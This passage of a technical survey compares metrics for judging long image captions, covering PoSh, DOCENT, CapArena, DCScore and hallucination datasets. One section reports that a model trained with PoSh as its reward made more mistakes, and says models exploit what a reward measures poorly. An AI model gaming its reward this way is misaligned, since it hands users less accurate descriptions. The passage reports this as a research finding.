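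3. **Average.** The program averages the scores in each direction:

Mistakes score = average score of the description's elements, looked up in the reference

Omissions score = average score of the reference's elements, looked up in the description

A high mistakes score means few mistakes. Scores can be fractional because PoSh averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 70% to 4 and 30% to 5, the element scores 4.3.

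Suppose the reference for the cat photograph is "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table." These are some of the questions PoSh would ask about the false caption, with plausible answers:

| Question about the reference | Score |
|---|---|
| Does it mention a cat? | 5 |
| Does it describe the cat as grey? | 5 |
| Does it describe the hat as red? | 1 |
| Does it say that the cat is holding the hat? | 1 |
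| Does it say that the cat is on the table? | 1 |
| Does it mention a cup? | 1 |

PoSh checks for objects before checking their attributes, so it wouldn't check the colour of the missing cup. Its prompt tells the model to accept paraphrases but not to infer unstated details, making it stricter than the prompt for Tri-HE's judge.

PoSh doesn't have to align the two graphs. If the reference calls three people a "trio" and the description mentions them one by one, a graph-matching program may find no counterpart for "trio", but a language model can still mark it as covered.

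### Telling one man from another

An attachment error assigns a real attribute or action to the wrong person or object. Ananthram and colleagues give the example of a painting with three figures, in which the man on the right pours water. One description gets this right, and another has the man in the centre pouring it. SPICE and CAPTURE both give the wrong description the higher score.

For example, suppose the reference is "A bearded man pours water. A young man kneels." and the description is "A young man pours water. A bearded man kneels." SPICE merges the two men into one, as it does with two cats, so the description gets a perfect score even though it swaps the men's actions.

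PoSh keeps the two men separate, but it then needs an unambiguous name for each, since the judge has to look them up in the other text and "man" could mean either. The program first tries attributes that only one man has, then relations, as in "man on horse". The language model rewrites these as natural phrases, and PoSh keeps the simplest one it can find in the other text. Here it would use "the young man" and "the bearded man". The reference doesn't include the young man pouring water or the bearded man kneeling, so two of the description's seven elements get low scores.

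The name PoSh uses for each man affects which words it marks as wrong. If it had identified the men by what they were doing, it would have found that the kneeling man was young, not bearded, and marked the adjectives instead of the actions.

### DOCENT: art students as judges

To test PoSh, Ananthram and colleagues built DOCENT, a collection of 1,750 paintings, sketches, sculptures and prints from the US National Gallery of Art. Experts had already described each work for people who can't see it. Their descriptions average 251 words and cover clothing, posture, gaze and position. The pictures contain nearly twice as many people as those in earlier collections, so there are more chances for attachment errors.

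Four models (LLaVA-1.6-7B, Molmo-7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) described 100 of the works, and 24 art history students judged the results. Half of the students marked the mistakes in 300 descriptions and the details in the references that the descriptions left out, which took 18 minutes per description. The other half made 600 pairwise comparisons, rating which description was better, and by how much, on mistakes, omissions and overall quality.

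The students had to mentally correct a description's mistakes before judging what it omitted. If a description called a woman a man, that counted as a mistake but not also as an omission.

Agreement on the comparisons was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for mistakes, 0.46 for overall quality and 0.41 for omissions. An art historian who writes such descriptions for a museum also judged some of the pairs. The students' ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the historian's for mistakes, but only about 0.5 for overall quality and omissions.

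### Strong on omissions, less so on mistakes

The table gives Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations calculated on ranks. They compare the difference between two descriptions' scores with the students' preference.

| Metric | What it receives | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | reference | 0.259 | 0.447 | 0.453 |
| SPICE | reference | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
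| Qwen3-32B, direct | reference | 0.282 | 0.286 | 0.289 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B, direct | reference and image | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.546 |
| DCScore | reference and image | 0.541 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5, direct | reference | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.540 |
| GPT-5, direct | image | 0.584 | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| GPT-5, direct | reference and image | 0.604 | 0.477 | 0.602 |
| PoSh | reference | 0.519 | 0.581 | 0.599 |

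PoSh is far better than the older graph metrics, especially on mistakes. It also has the highest correlation for omissions by a clear margin.

Whether PoSh beats GPT-5 depends on what GPT-5 is given. In the paper's main results, GPT-5 reads only the two texts, and PoSh beats it on all three measures. The appendix adds versions of GPT-5 that saw the picture. With the picture and the reference, GPT-5 was better than PoSh on mistakes and equal to it on overall quality. With the picture but no reference, it did nearly as well.

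Ananthram and colleagues also ran Cho and colleagues' question-based method, which checks each claim against the image. Its correlations were all below 0.1. They point out that it was designed for prompts of at most three sentences, and it cannot tell two men apart.

### Which words are wrong?

Because every graph element keeps a link to its words, PoSh can highlight likely errors in a description. Ananthram and colleagues compared these highlights with the students' markings using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for marked and unmarked words so that the many correct words don't dominate the result.

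| Method | Mistakes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| Embeddings of four-word phrases | 0.483 | 0.641 |
| Embeddings of PoSh's graph elements | 0.514 | 0.658 |
| PoSh | 0.580 | 0.680 |

PoSh is only a little better than chance at finding mistakes, and even that is a best case because the figures use the cutoff that gave the highest F1 on the test itself. The result is better evidence that averaging over dozens of elements hides a lot of noise than it is for the paper's claim that PoSh's scores are interpretable. Averaging doesn't help an editor who wants to know which words to change.

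PoSh's separate parts did much better when checked by hand. On ten descriptions, the extracted elements had an average F1 of 0.892. On 620 questions from two pairs of texts, the judge's answers had an F1 of 0.852 overall and 0.941 for the description's elements.

The reference probably explains much of the gap between 0.941 and 0.580. The judge checks whether the reference mentions a detail, while the students marked what was false about the picture. Like SPICE, PoSh therefore counts a true detail against the description if the expert left it out of the reference, and Ananthram and colleagues list such details among the sources of error.

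Relations were the weakest part of the extraction. The parser found 79% of them and attached 85% of those to the right subject. So about a third of the relations were missing or attached to the wrong subject, which limits how many attachment errors PoSh can catch.

### Training a model to score well

Ananthram and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 DOCENT images. They trained one to imitate the expert descriptions and the other by reinforcement learning, with PoSh's score as the reward. Seven graduate students then rated the PoSh-trained version's descriptions of 40 works against the other version's, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

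| | Average rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | −0.243 | 0.235 |
| Omissions | +0.432 | 0.464 |
| Overall quality | +0.135 | 0.184 |

Training on PoSh reduced omissions but increased mistakes. Overall quality improved slightly, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only 40 pairs, and the students who judged them barely agreed with each other. The pattern fits the correlations, since PoSh measures omissions better than mistakes and a model will exploit whatever its reward measures badly.

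Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, warn that a model rewarded for coverage can raise its score just by writing more. They split the reference into claims without building a graph, and a language model labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or missing from the caption. Their reward penalizes contradictions and excessive length but, unlike PoSh, doesn't penalize details that the reference doesn't mention.

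### HalFscore and DCScore

HalFscore, the metric in *PerturboLLaVA*, uses GPT-4o both to help build the graphs and to compare them. GPT-4o extracts triples from the caption and a detailed human description, and a program joins them into two graphs. GPT-4o then lists the hallucinated and omitted items, and the program uses these lists to calculate precision, recall and F1.

A worked example shows how unreliable this matching can be. GPT-4o lists six hallucinations in a caption describing three children in the snow. It lists five of them, including a pink jacket and an orange hat, because the human description doesn't mention them. But GPT-4o also lists a "black and orange beanie cap" from the human description as an omission, and this could well be the same hat.

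GPT-4o also labels a car in the wrong place as an "incorrect object", though only its position is wrong. If it does this often, HalFscore's breakdown by type of error will overcount object errors. For LLaVA-1.5, 28.1% of the items were object hallucinations, 10.5% relation hallucinations and 8.1% attribute hallucinations.

In a small study, people compared captions by four models. Their judgements had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with HalFscore's precision and 0.78 with its recall. These figures seem likely to come from four model averages. If so, a correlation of at least 0.81 in size, positive or negative, would occur by chance between unrelated numbers about one time in five.

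DCScore, from *Painting with Words*, uses lists of claims instead of a graph. A language model splits the caption into the smallest claims that make sense on their own, and experts do the same for the reference. A language model then matches the two lists, and GPT-4o checks each of the caption's claims against the image.

Precision = true claims in the caption ÷ all claims in the caption

Recall = (matched claims + true extra claims) ÷ (reference claims + true extra claims)

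True extra claims are those the reference doesn't mention. For the cat photograph, suppose the reference says only that the cat is grey and wearing a hat. A caption that adds that the hat is white and the cat is under the table has four true claims, so its DCScore precision is 4/4 and its recall is (2 + 2)/(2 + 2). PoSh would give the two additions low scores. If the caption called the hat red instead of white, DCScore's precision would fall to 3/4.

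The final score averages two F1 scores, one for all claims and one for those that describe something visible. On 500 captions, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.40 for a GPT-4 judge that graded whole captions and 0.22 for SPICE. The paper attributes the human ratings to "X experienced annotators", where "X" is apparently an unfilled placeholder. With short COCO-style references, the correlation was still 0.55, probably because the image check doesn't depend on them.

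DCScore did less well on DOCENT. It was slightly better than PoSh on mistakes but much worse on omissions, which Ananthram and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o failing to extract every detail from the long references.

### CapArena: captions in head-to-head contests

DOCENT contains only art. The main test for photographs is *CapArena*, for which Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked people to rate captions from 1 to 5. Agreement was low because most captions covered the main content, so the researchers instead showed annotators an image with two anonymous captions and asked which was better, allowing ties.

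The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They made 6,522 judgements of captions written by 14 models and by people, averaging 142 seconds per judgement. Their guidelines were to reward precision and useful detail, penalize hallucinated objects strictly, and remember that longer captions weren't necessarily better.

Cheng and colleagues test how well metrics agree with human verdicts in two ways. Caption-level agreement is the share of contests in which the metric and the annotator give the same verdict, including ties. By this measure, two annotators agreed 68.3% of the time. For model-level agreement, they rank the 14 models using the metric's verdicts and compare the result with the human ranking.

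| Metric | Tested by | Same verdict | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Cheng and colleagues | 41.7% | 0.275 | 0.231 |
| CAPTURE | Cheng and colleagues | 52.5% | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| Longer caption wins | Cheng and colleagues | 58.5% | 0.710 | 0.582 |
| PoSh | Ananthram and colleagues | 59.2% | 0.931 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o, scores each caption | Ananthram and colleagues | 55.4% | 0.890 | 0.802 |
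| GPT-4o, compares the pair | Cheng and colleagues | 62.7% | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5, scores each caption | Ananthram and colleagues | 62.1% | 0.934 | 0.846 |
| LLaVA-Critic, compares the pair | Cheng and colleagues | 60.9% | 0.903 | 0.736 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | Ananthram and colleagues | 64.0% | 0.987 | 0.934 |

All the direct judges in the table saw the image, and all but the LLaVA-Critic in Cheng and colleagues' test also had the human reference.

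In comparisons between two captions, PoSh was barely better than choosing the longer one. It ranked models much better than length did, so its errors must have favoured particular models less. PoSh can't simply have been rewarding length, because it also agreed with the students on DOCENT, who tended to prefer shorter descriptions.

LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained to evaluate other models' answers, beat PoSh on all three measures. Of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 models, LLaVA-Critic put about three in the wrong order and PoSh about nine. Ananthram and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Critic did better partly because CapArena's images are simple, with fewer than two people in 95% of them. On 167 contests whose images showed at least three people, PoSh's tau was 0.581 and LLaVA-Critic's was 0.550. The difference amounts to one or two pairs of models, which is too few to show that PoSh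 is better on crowded scenes.

GPT-4o's two results suggest that how captions are presented matters as much as which model judges them. GPT-4o agreed with people in 62.7% of comparisons when it was given both captions together, but in only 55.4% when it scored them separately. The prompts also differed between the two setups. Many of PoSh's apparent wins over direct judges are against judges that scored one caption at a time.

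Lin and colleagues tested the older graph metrics on CapArena with DiscoSG's parser. Replacing merged FACTUAL graphs with graphs from Refiner-large raised tau from 0.363 to 0.407 for SPICE, from 0.495 to 0.538 for Bi-SoftSPICE and from 0.538 to 0.582 for CAPTURE. Each metric put two more pairs of models in the right order. CAPTURE, the best of the three, only matches a rule that always picks the longer caption.

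Their table also gives GPT-4o a tau of 0.943 and a Spearman correlation of 0.846, but Cheng and colleagues report these values the other way round. The CIDEr figures are switched in the same way. The columns are in the right order in the other rows, so the GPT-4o row is almost certainly a copying error.

### What does the graph add?

The best evidence that the graph helps is the comparison with Qwen3-32B on DOCENT. PoSh uses a model from the same family with less than half as many parameters, yet its scores correlated about twice as strongly with the students' overall judgements. Some of this gap comes from PoSh's finer scores, since a judge that gives whole-number grades often gives two descriptions the same one, which lowers its correlation. But PoSh also matched the students' verdict more often, by 9 percentage points on both omissions and overall quality, though by only 3 points on mistakes.

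A checklist should help most with omissions. A judge comparing a description with a 251-word reference can easily overlook a missing detail, while PoSh checks every detail it extracts from the reference. On DOCENT, every direct judge did much worse than PoSh on omissions, even when given the image.

PoSh is also easy to reproduce, because anyone can run the same open models and get the same scores. Scoring a description takes about two seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Commercial judges can change or disappear, as happened to the GPT-4 judge in Tri-HE. *CapProbe* recommends comparing results only when the same model reads all the captions, which is easier to guarantee with open models.

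However, the graph seems unnecessary for finding mistakes if the judge is strong and can see the image. GPT-5 had only the image and still did better than PoSh, so it didn't need an expert description, which most images lack. It also ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate what direct judges can do now. A stronger reader might improve PoSh as well.

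Ananthram and colleagues prefer a human reference to the image because a judge that shares the captioning model's mistakes could be dangerous for blind users who rely on the descriptions. But DOCENT's figures for mistakes suggest that seeing the image helped GPT-5, at least, more than any shared errors hurt it.

Many researchers already have language models judge captions directly. CapArena-Auto, an automatic version of CapArena, has GPT-4o compare a model's captions for 600 images with those of three other models, for about $4. *RubiCap* (2026) evaluates its captioning models with similar comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, alongside CAPTURE and other metrics. Other researchers train judges on human ratings, and *VELA* (2025) introduces 32,246 human judgements of long captions for this purpose.

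Trained metrics can also be much smaller. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore++*, argue that large language-model judges are too slow for large benchmarks. Their metric uses the image and gives each score a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. The range contained the rating 81–98% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but less often on unfamiliar data. The ranges also widened for artwork, which gave some warning that the scores were less certain.

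None of these tests isolates the graph's effect. Unlike a direct judge, PoSh splits the text into small claims, keeps track of which person each claim is about, and averages many scores. DCScore splits the text without a graph and beat a direct GPT-4 judge on its own test set, so splitting may account for much of PoSh's advantage. To test this, researchers could give Qwen3-14B the same claims as a plain list, without the names that distinguish one man from another, and see how many attachment errors it misses.

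## Errors marked by people, and those that triples cannot express

PoSh and the systems before it can find only the errors that their graphs can express. Three recent datasets help estimate how many errors this leaves out, because they contain texts in which people have marked the wrong words. None of them tests a scene graph as a detector, so they show which errors triples could express but not how many a program would catch.

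### Three collections of marked errors

VisionHall, the dataset in *ZINA*, contains descriptions that twelve models generated for 4,759 images. Crowd workers clicked on the wrong words and labeled each with an error type. The researchers added text and fact, two types from an earlier detector called UniHD, to SPICE's three types. They then added number after finding frequent counting errors in a trial with 200 descriptions.

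For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images, 200 each of screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Paid annotators corrected the captions with as few changes as possible, and a program marked the words they had changed. The benchmark has ten types of error: category (the wrong object), colour, shape, material, spatial relation, number, written text, scene, camera and other.

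In SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, 27 teams built programs to find errors in answers to questions about images. The data come from SHEEP, which Mickus, Savelli and colleagues built (*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, 2026). The answers are in English, French, Italian and Chinese, and three people marked the errors in each answer. In an example from *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a picture shows only three apples, so the answer "There are five apples and a banana" contains a miscount ("five") and an invention ("a banana"). The other error types are mischaracterisation, misread text and "other".

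| | VisionHall | DetailVerifyBench | SHEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by models | 6,854 | 1,000 | 18,400 |
| Texts with deliberate errors | 20,000, made with o3-mini | the same 1,000, corrected and then altered by Gemini 3 Flash | 1,600, written by people or translated from their answers |
| Check on annotators | no agreement figure | 97% threshold for accepting a batch | alpha of 0.41 to 0.57 |
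| Best detection score | F1 of 0.45 | F1 of 0.13 on real errors, 0.66 on deliberate ones | overlap of 0.51 |

Overlap here means the number of characters that both the program and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51 as the best average overlap over the four languages.

These scores aren't comparable because VisionHall gives the program a detailed human description along with the image, while DetailVerifyBench gives it only the image and the caption. On VisionHall, GPT-4o scored 0.29 with both the description and the image and 0.27 with the description alone, so it made little use of the image.

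The best F1 of 0.13 also makes detection look harder than it was. About 37% of the captions had no errors, and they seem to count as zero whatever the model does. That would help explain why Seed2.0-pro's overall recall was 0.12 when its recall was higher on seven of the eight error types reported separately. If clean captions count as zero, no model could score above 0.63, and the best F1 on captions with errors would be about 0.21, which is still low.

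Deliberate errors were much easier to find than real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on deliberate errors and 0.12 on real ones, even though Wang and colleagues had removed any deliberate errors that GPT-5.2 could spot without the image. The models ranked similarly on the two tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, so deliberate errors can still be used to compare detectors, but they overstate how many real errors a detector would catch. The graph metrics' results on FOIL may also be too favourable, because FOIL contains deliberate errors too.

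### When only one annotator in three objects

Annotators often disagreed about whether an answer in SHEEP contained any error. Two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time for randomly chosen model answers, and just under 80% of the time for answers with deliberate errors. These rates correspond to scores of 0.41 and 0.57 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha that treats both verdicts as equally likely by chance.

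The annotators disagreed even more about which words were wrong. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that only one person had marked 80–86% of the marked characters. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, report that all three annotators agreed on only 8.1% of the marked text in the English training data.

Much of this disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. One French answer describes a black sheep grazing with its head down. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked the whole answer, another marked two long passages and the third marked four shorter ones. Triples would avoid this problem because people would judge the claim (sheep, eating, grass) as a whole, though they could still disagree about whether it was true.

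In the competition's leading system, Ehsan and colleagues had five vision-language models mark each answer and kept the characters that at least two models marked. On average, 0.11 annotators had marked the characters that no model marked, and 2.07 had marked those that all five models marked. A caption checker could use such votes to decide which alarms a person should look at first.

### How many errors fall outside the three kinds?

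VisionHall allows the most direct estimate. The first row below covers all twelve models, and the other rows cover the three that *ZINA* reports separately. All figures are percentages of the marked errors.

| Descriptions by | Number | Text | Fact | Outside object, attribute and relation | Outside if numbers become attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 10.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 18.3 | 7.8 |
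| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.8 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.2 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 9.4 |

Objects, attributes and relations cover roughly three quarters to five sixths of the errors. Storing numbers as attributes, as SPICE does, raises this to between 82% and 92%. For the three newer models, most of the remaining errors are misread text. Misread text is much rarer across all twelve models, perhaps because the older ones seldom tried to quote signs.

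The annotators' instructions define relation errors only as errors in spatial relationships. They don't specify how to label the error when a caption describes a cat as "holding" a hat that it is wearing. The 9.1% of errors labelled as relations may therefore leave out many wrong actions.

SHEEP's categories divide errors differently. "Invention" covers absent objects, properties and events, while "mischaracterisation" covers wrong objects, colours, activities and positions. Together they make up 80–88% of the errors, depending on the language, and the other 12–20% involve counts, text and everything else. These shares are only a rough guide to ordinary captions, because many of the questions were designed to provoke errors, and for about half of the models' answers, Mickus and colleagues used a Gemma 3 judge to find more miscounts and misread text. Some inventions may also be claims that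 a triple can't express.

Errors also vary with the type of image. In DetailVerifyBench, text errors were the most common in screenshots and charts, while spatial relation errors were the most common in film frames and posters. Film frames and posters accounted for 69% of the roughly 1,700 real errors, so relations were the largest category overall. Only nine errors concerned the scene or the camera. Nature photographs, the type closest to COCO's images, had about one error for every 430 words of caption. With errors this rare, even small gaps in an image graph would make most flagged errors false alarms.

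The errors outside the three kinds were often the easiest to detect. In DetailVerifyBench, the best model for misread text found 40% of the wrong words, while no model found more than 16% of the wrong words describing spatial relations. For Ehsan and colleagues' system, the correlation with the annotators' markings was 0.45 for misread text and 0.40 for miscounts, but only 0.24 for inventions and 0.21 for mischaracterisations.

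A triple can express a relation error exactly, but the error can still be hard to find because checking it requires reliable evidence about the picture. Text-recognition software can check for misread text without a graph, even though triples express such errors poorly.

### Claims that a richer graph could hold

A caption might say "a cat with four legs" when the cat has three, and one of SHEEP's sources contains pictures of three-legged cats to test for this error. The triple (cat, has, leg) is true either way, but the attribute (leg, four) would conflict with (leg, three) in the image graph. Exact matching would find the error, but soft matching would probably give partial credit. Getting the right number into the image graph is harder. A program can count the graph's objects, but the count will be too low if annotators left some out. An object detector is a better source for small counts.

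Written text can also be an attribute. If a caption mentions "a sign that says SHOP" and the sign says STOP, the program can compare (sign, "SHOP") with (sign, "STOP"). It has to compare the letters rather than use synonym lists or embeddings, which match words by meaning. The text for the image graph should come from a program built to read text in images.

Some relations involve three things. For the caption "A girl hands the cup to the cat and the hat to the dog," ordinary triples would record that the girl hands over a cup, hands over a hat, hands something to a cat and hands something to a dog. A caption that swapped the cup and the hat would produce the same four triples. Giving each act of handing its own node, linked to the giver, the object and the recipient, can distinguish the two captions. Charts need the same treatment, since "Sales reached 40 in March" connects a quantity, a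 value and a month.

"The cat is bigger than the dog" fits into a triple, but the image graph is unlikely to contain it. A picture with ten animals allows 90 such comparisons, so storing each animal's size and calculating the answer makes more sense. As with "behind", the calculation needs depth as well as the animals' bounding boxes, because a cat near the camera can fill more of the picture than a dog in the distance.

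Captions also describe the picture itself, as in "The photograph shows the cat from above." An extra node for the photograph could hold the viewpoint as an attribute, but checking it may be difficult. When Wang and colleagues added false claims about the camera, no model found more than 33% of the wrong words, compared with up to 89% for false claims about written text.

### Claims that need another kind of check

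For "No one is sitting at the table", a parser may produce (person, sitting at, table), which is the opposite of the claim. Jiang and colleagues' method of parsing each sentence with and without its negation words can recover the missing "no", so the graph could mark the triple as denied. Finding one seated person would disprove the denial, but the image graph may lack the triple even when someone is seated. If the graph records half of the true relations, a program that treats missing triples as false will accept half of the false denials. It would be better to search the image for a seated person.

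Quantifiers cause a similar problem. "Most of the cats are wearing hats" is true if three cats out of five have hats and false if only two do, but (cat, wearing, hat) is correct in both cases. With a separate node for each cat, a program can test the claim:

number of cats wearing hats > number of cats ÷ 2

This works only if the graph includes every cat and every hat. If the annotators recorded only two of the three hats, the program will reject a true claim. Recording every relevant object matters more here than having a larger set of relations.

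Mood and intention require judgement. "The cat looks sad because its owner has left" could become (cat, sad), but the graph would then record one annotator's interpretation as a fact. A relation triple also cannot express "because", which connects two claims instead of two objects.

The guidelines for SHEEP accept an inference if the picture gives enough evidence for it. They allow "He looks sad because he lost his job" if the man's face and posture look sad and he is, for example, packing up his office beside a termination notice. Calling a man a teacher is an error unless something like a classroom of students makes it very clear that he is one. A checker for such claims should show the evidence to several people, or to a vision-language model, and report how many accept the inference. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by telling Gemini not to describe emotional atmosphere or predict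 what would happen next.

A caption sentence such as "The scene has a timeless charm" is too vague to test. A graph-based score would count it as unsupported and lower the caption's precision, even though it makes no factual claim. The program should label such sentences untestable and leave them out of the total.

Some captions make specific claims that the image can't settle. SHEEP's guidelines treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as an error if the beach could be anywhere, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. In practice, Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators had marked some correct locations as hallucinations because they were hard to verify from the picture. Searching outside sources could settle some of these cases, as well as some involving the names of people and places in VisionHall's fact category.

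### A wrong shade or an invented child

Most graph scores count errors without weighting them by how serious they are. For example, the correct caption "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table" has seven elements. Calling the hat cream makes one of them wrong and lowers the SPICE score to 6/7, or 0.86. Adding "There is a child" to the correct caption introduces an eighth, false element but lowers the score only to 14/15, or 0.93. SPICE therefore penalizes the wrong shade more than the invented child, though few readers would consider it the worse error.

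Scores based on marked text have a different bias, because longer errors count for more. In VisionHall, the average fact error is 2.99 words long and the average number error is 1.18. A word-by-word score would give the average fact error about as much weight as two and a half number errors.

Some metrics assign weights, but the weights differ. CompreCap, for example, gives relations more than twice the weight that CAPTURE does. HalCECE's WordNet distances are a rough guide to how bad a wrong object is, but a serious error, such as calling a woman a man, can involve two words that are close in WordNet.

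None of the three datasets records severity. SHEEP's annotator counts are no substitute, since all three people might mark an obvious but trivial mistake while only one notices a serious one. The counts could still be useful alongside a separate rating:

Cost of an error = share of annotators who mark it × severity

Researchers could estimate how severe errors are by showing people two captions of the same image, each with one error, and asking which is worse. The answers would probably depend on what the caption is for. A wrong number in a description of a medicine label could harm a blind reader, but the same mistake would hardly matter in a caption for a holiday photograph.
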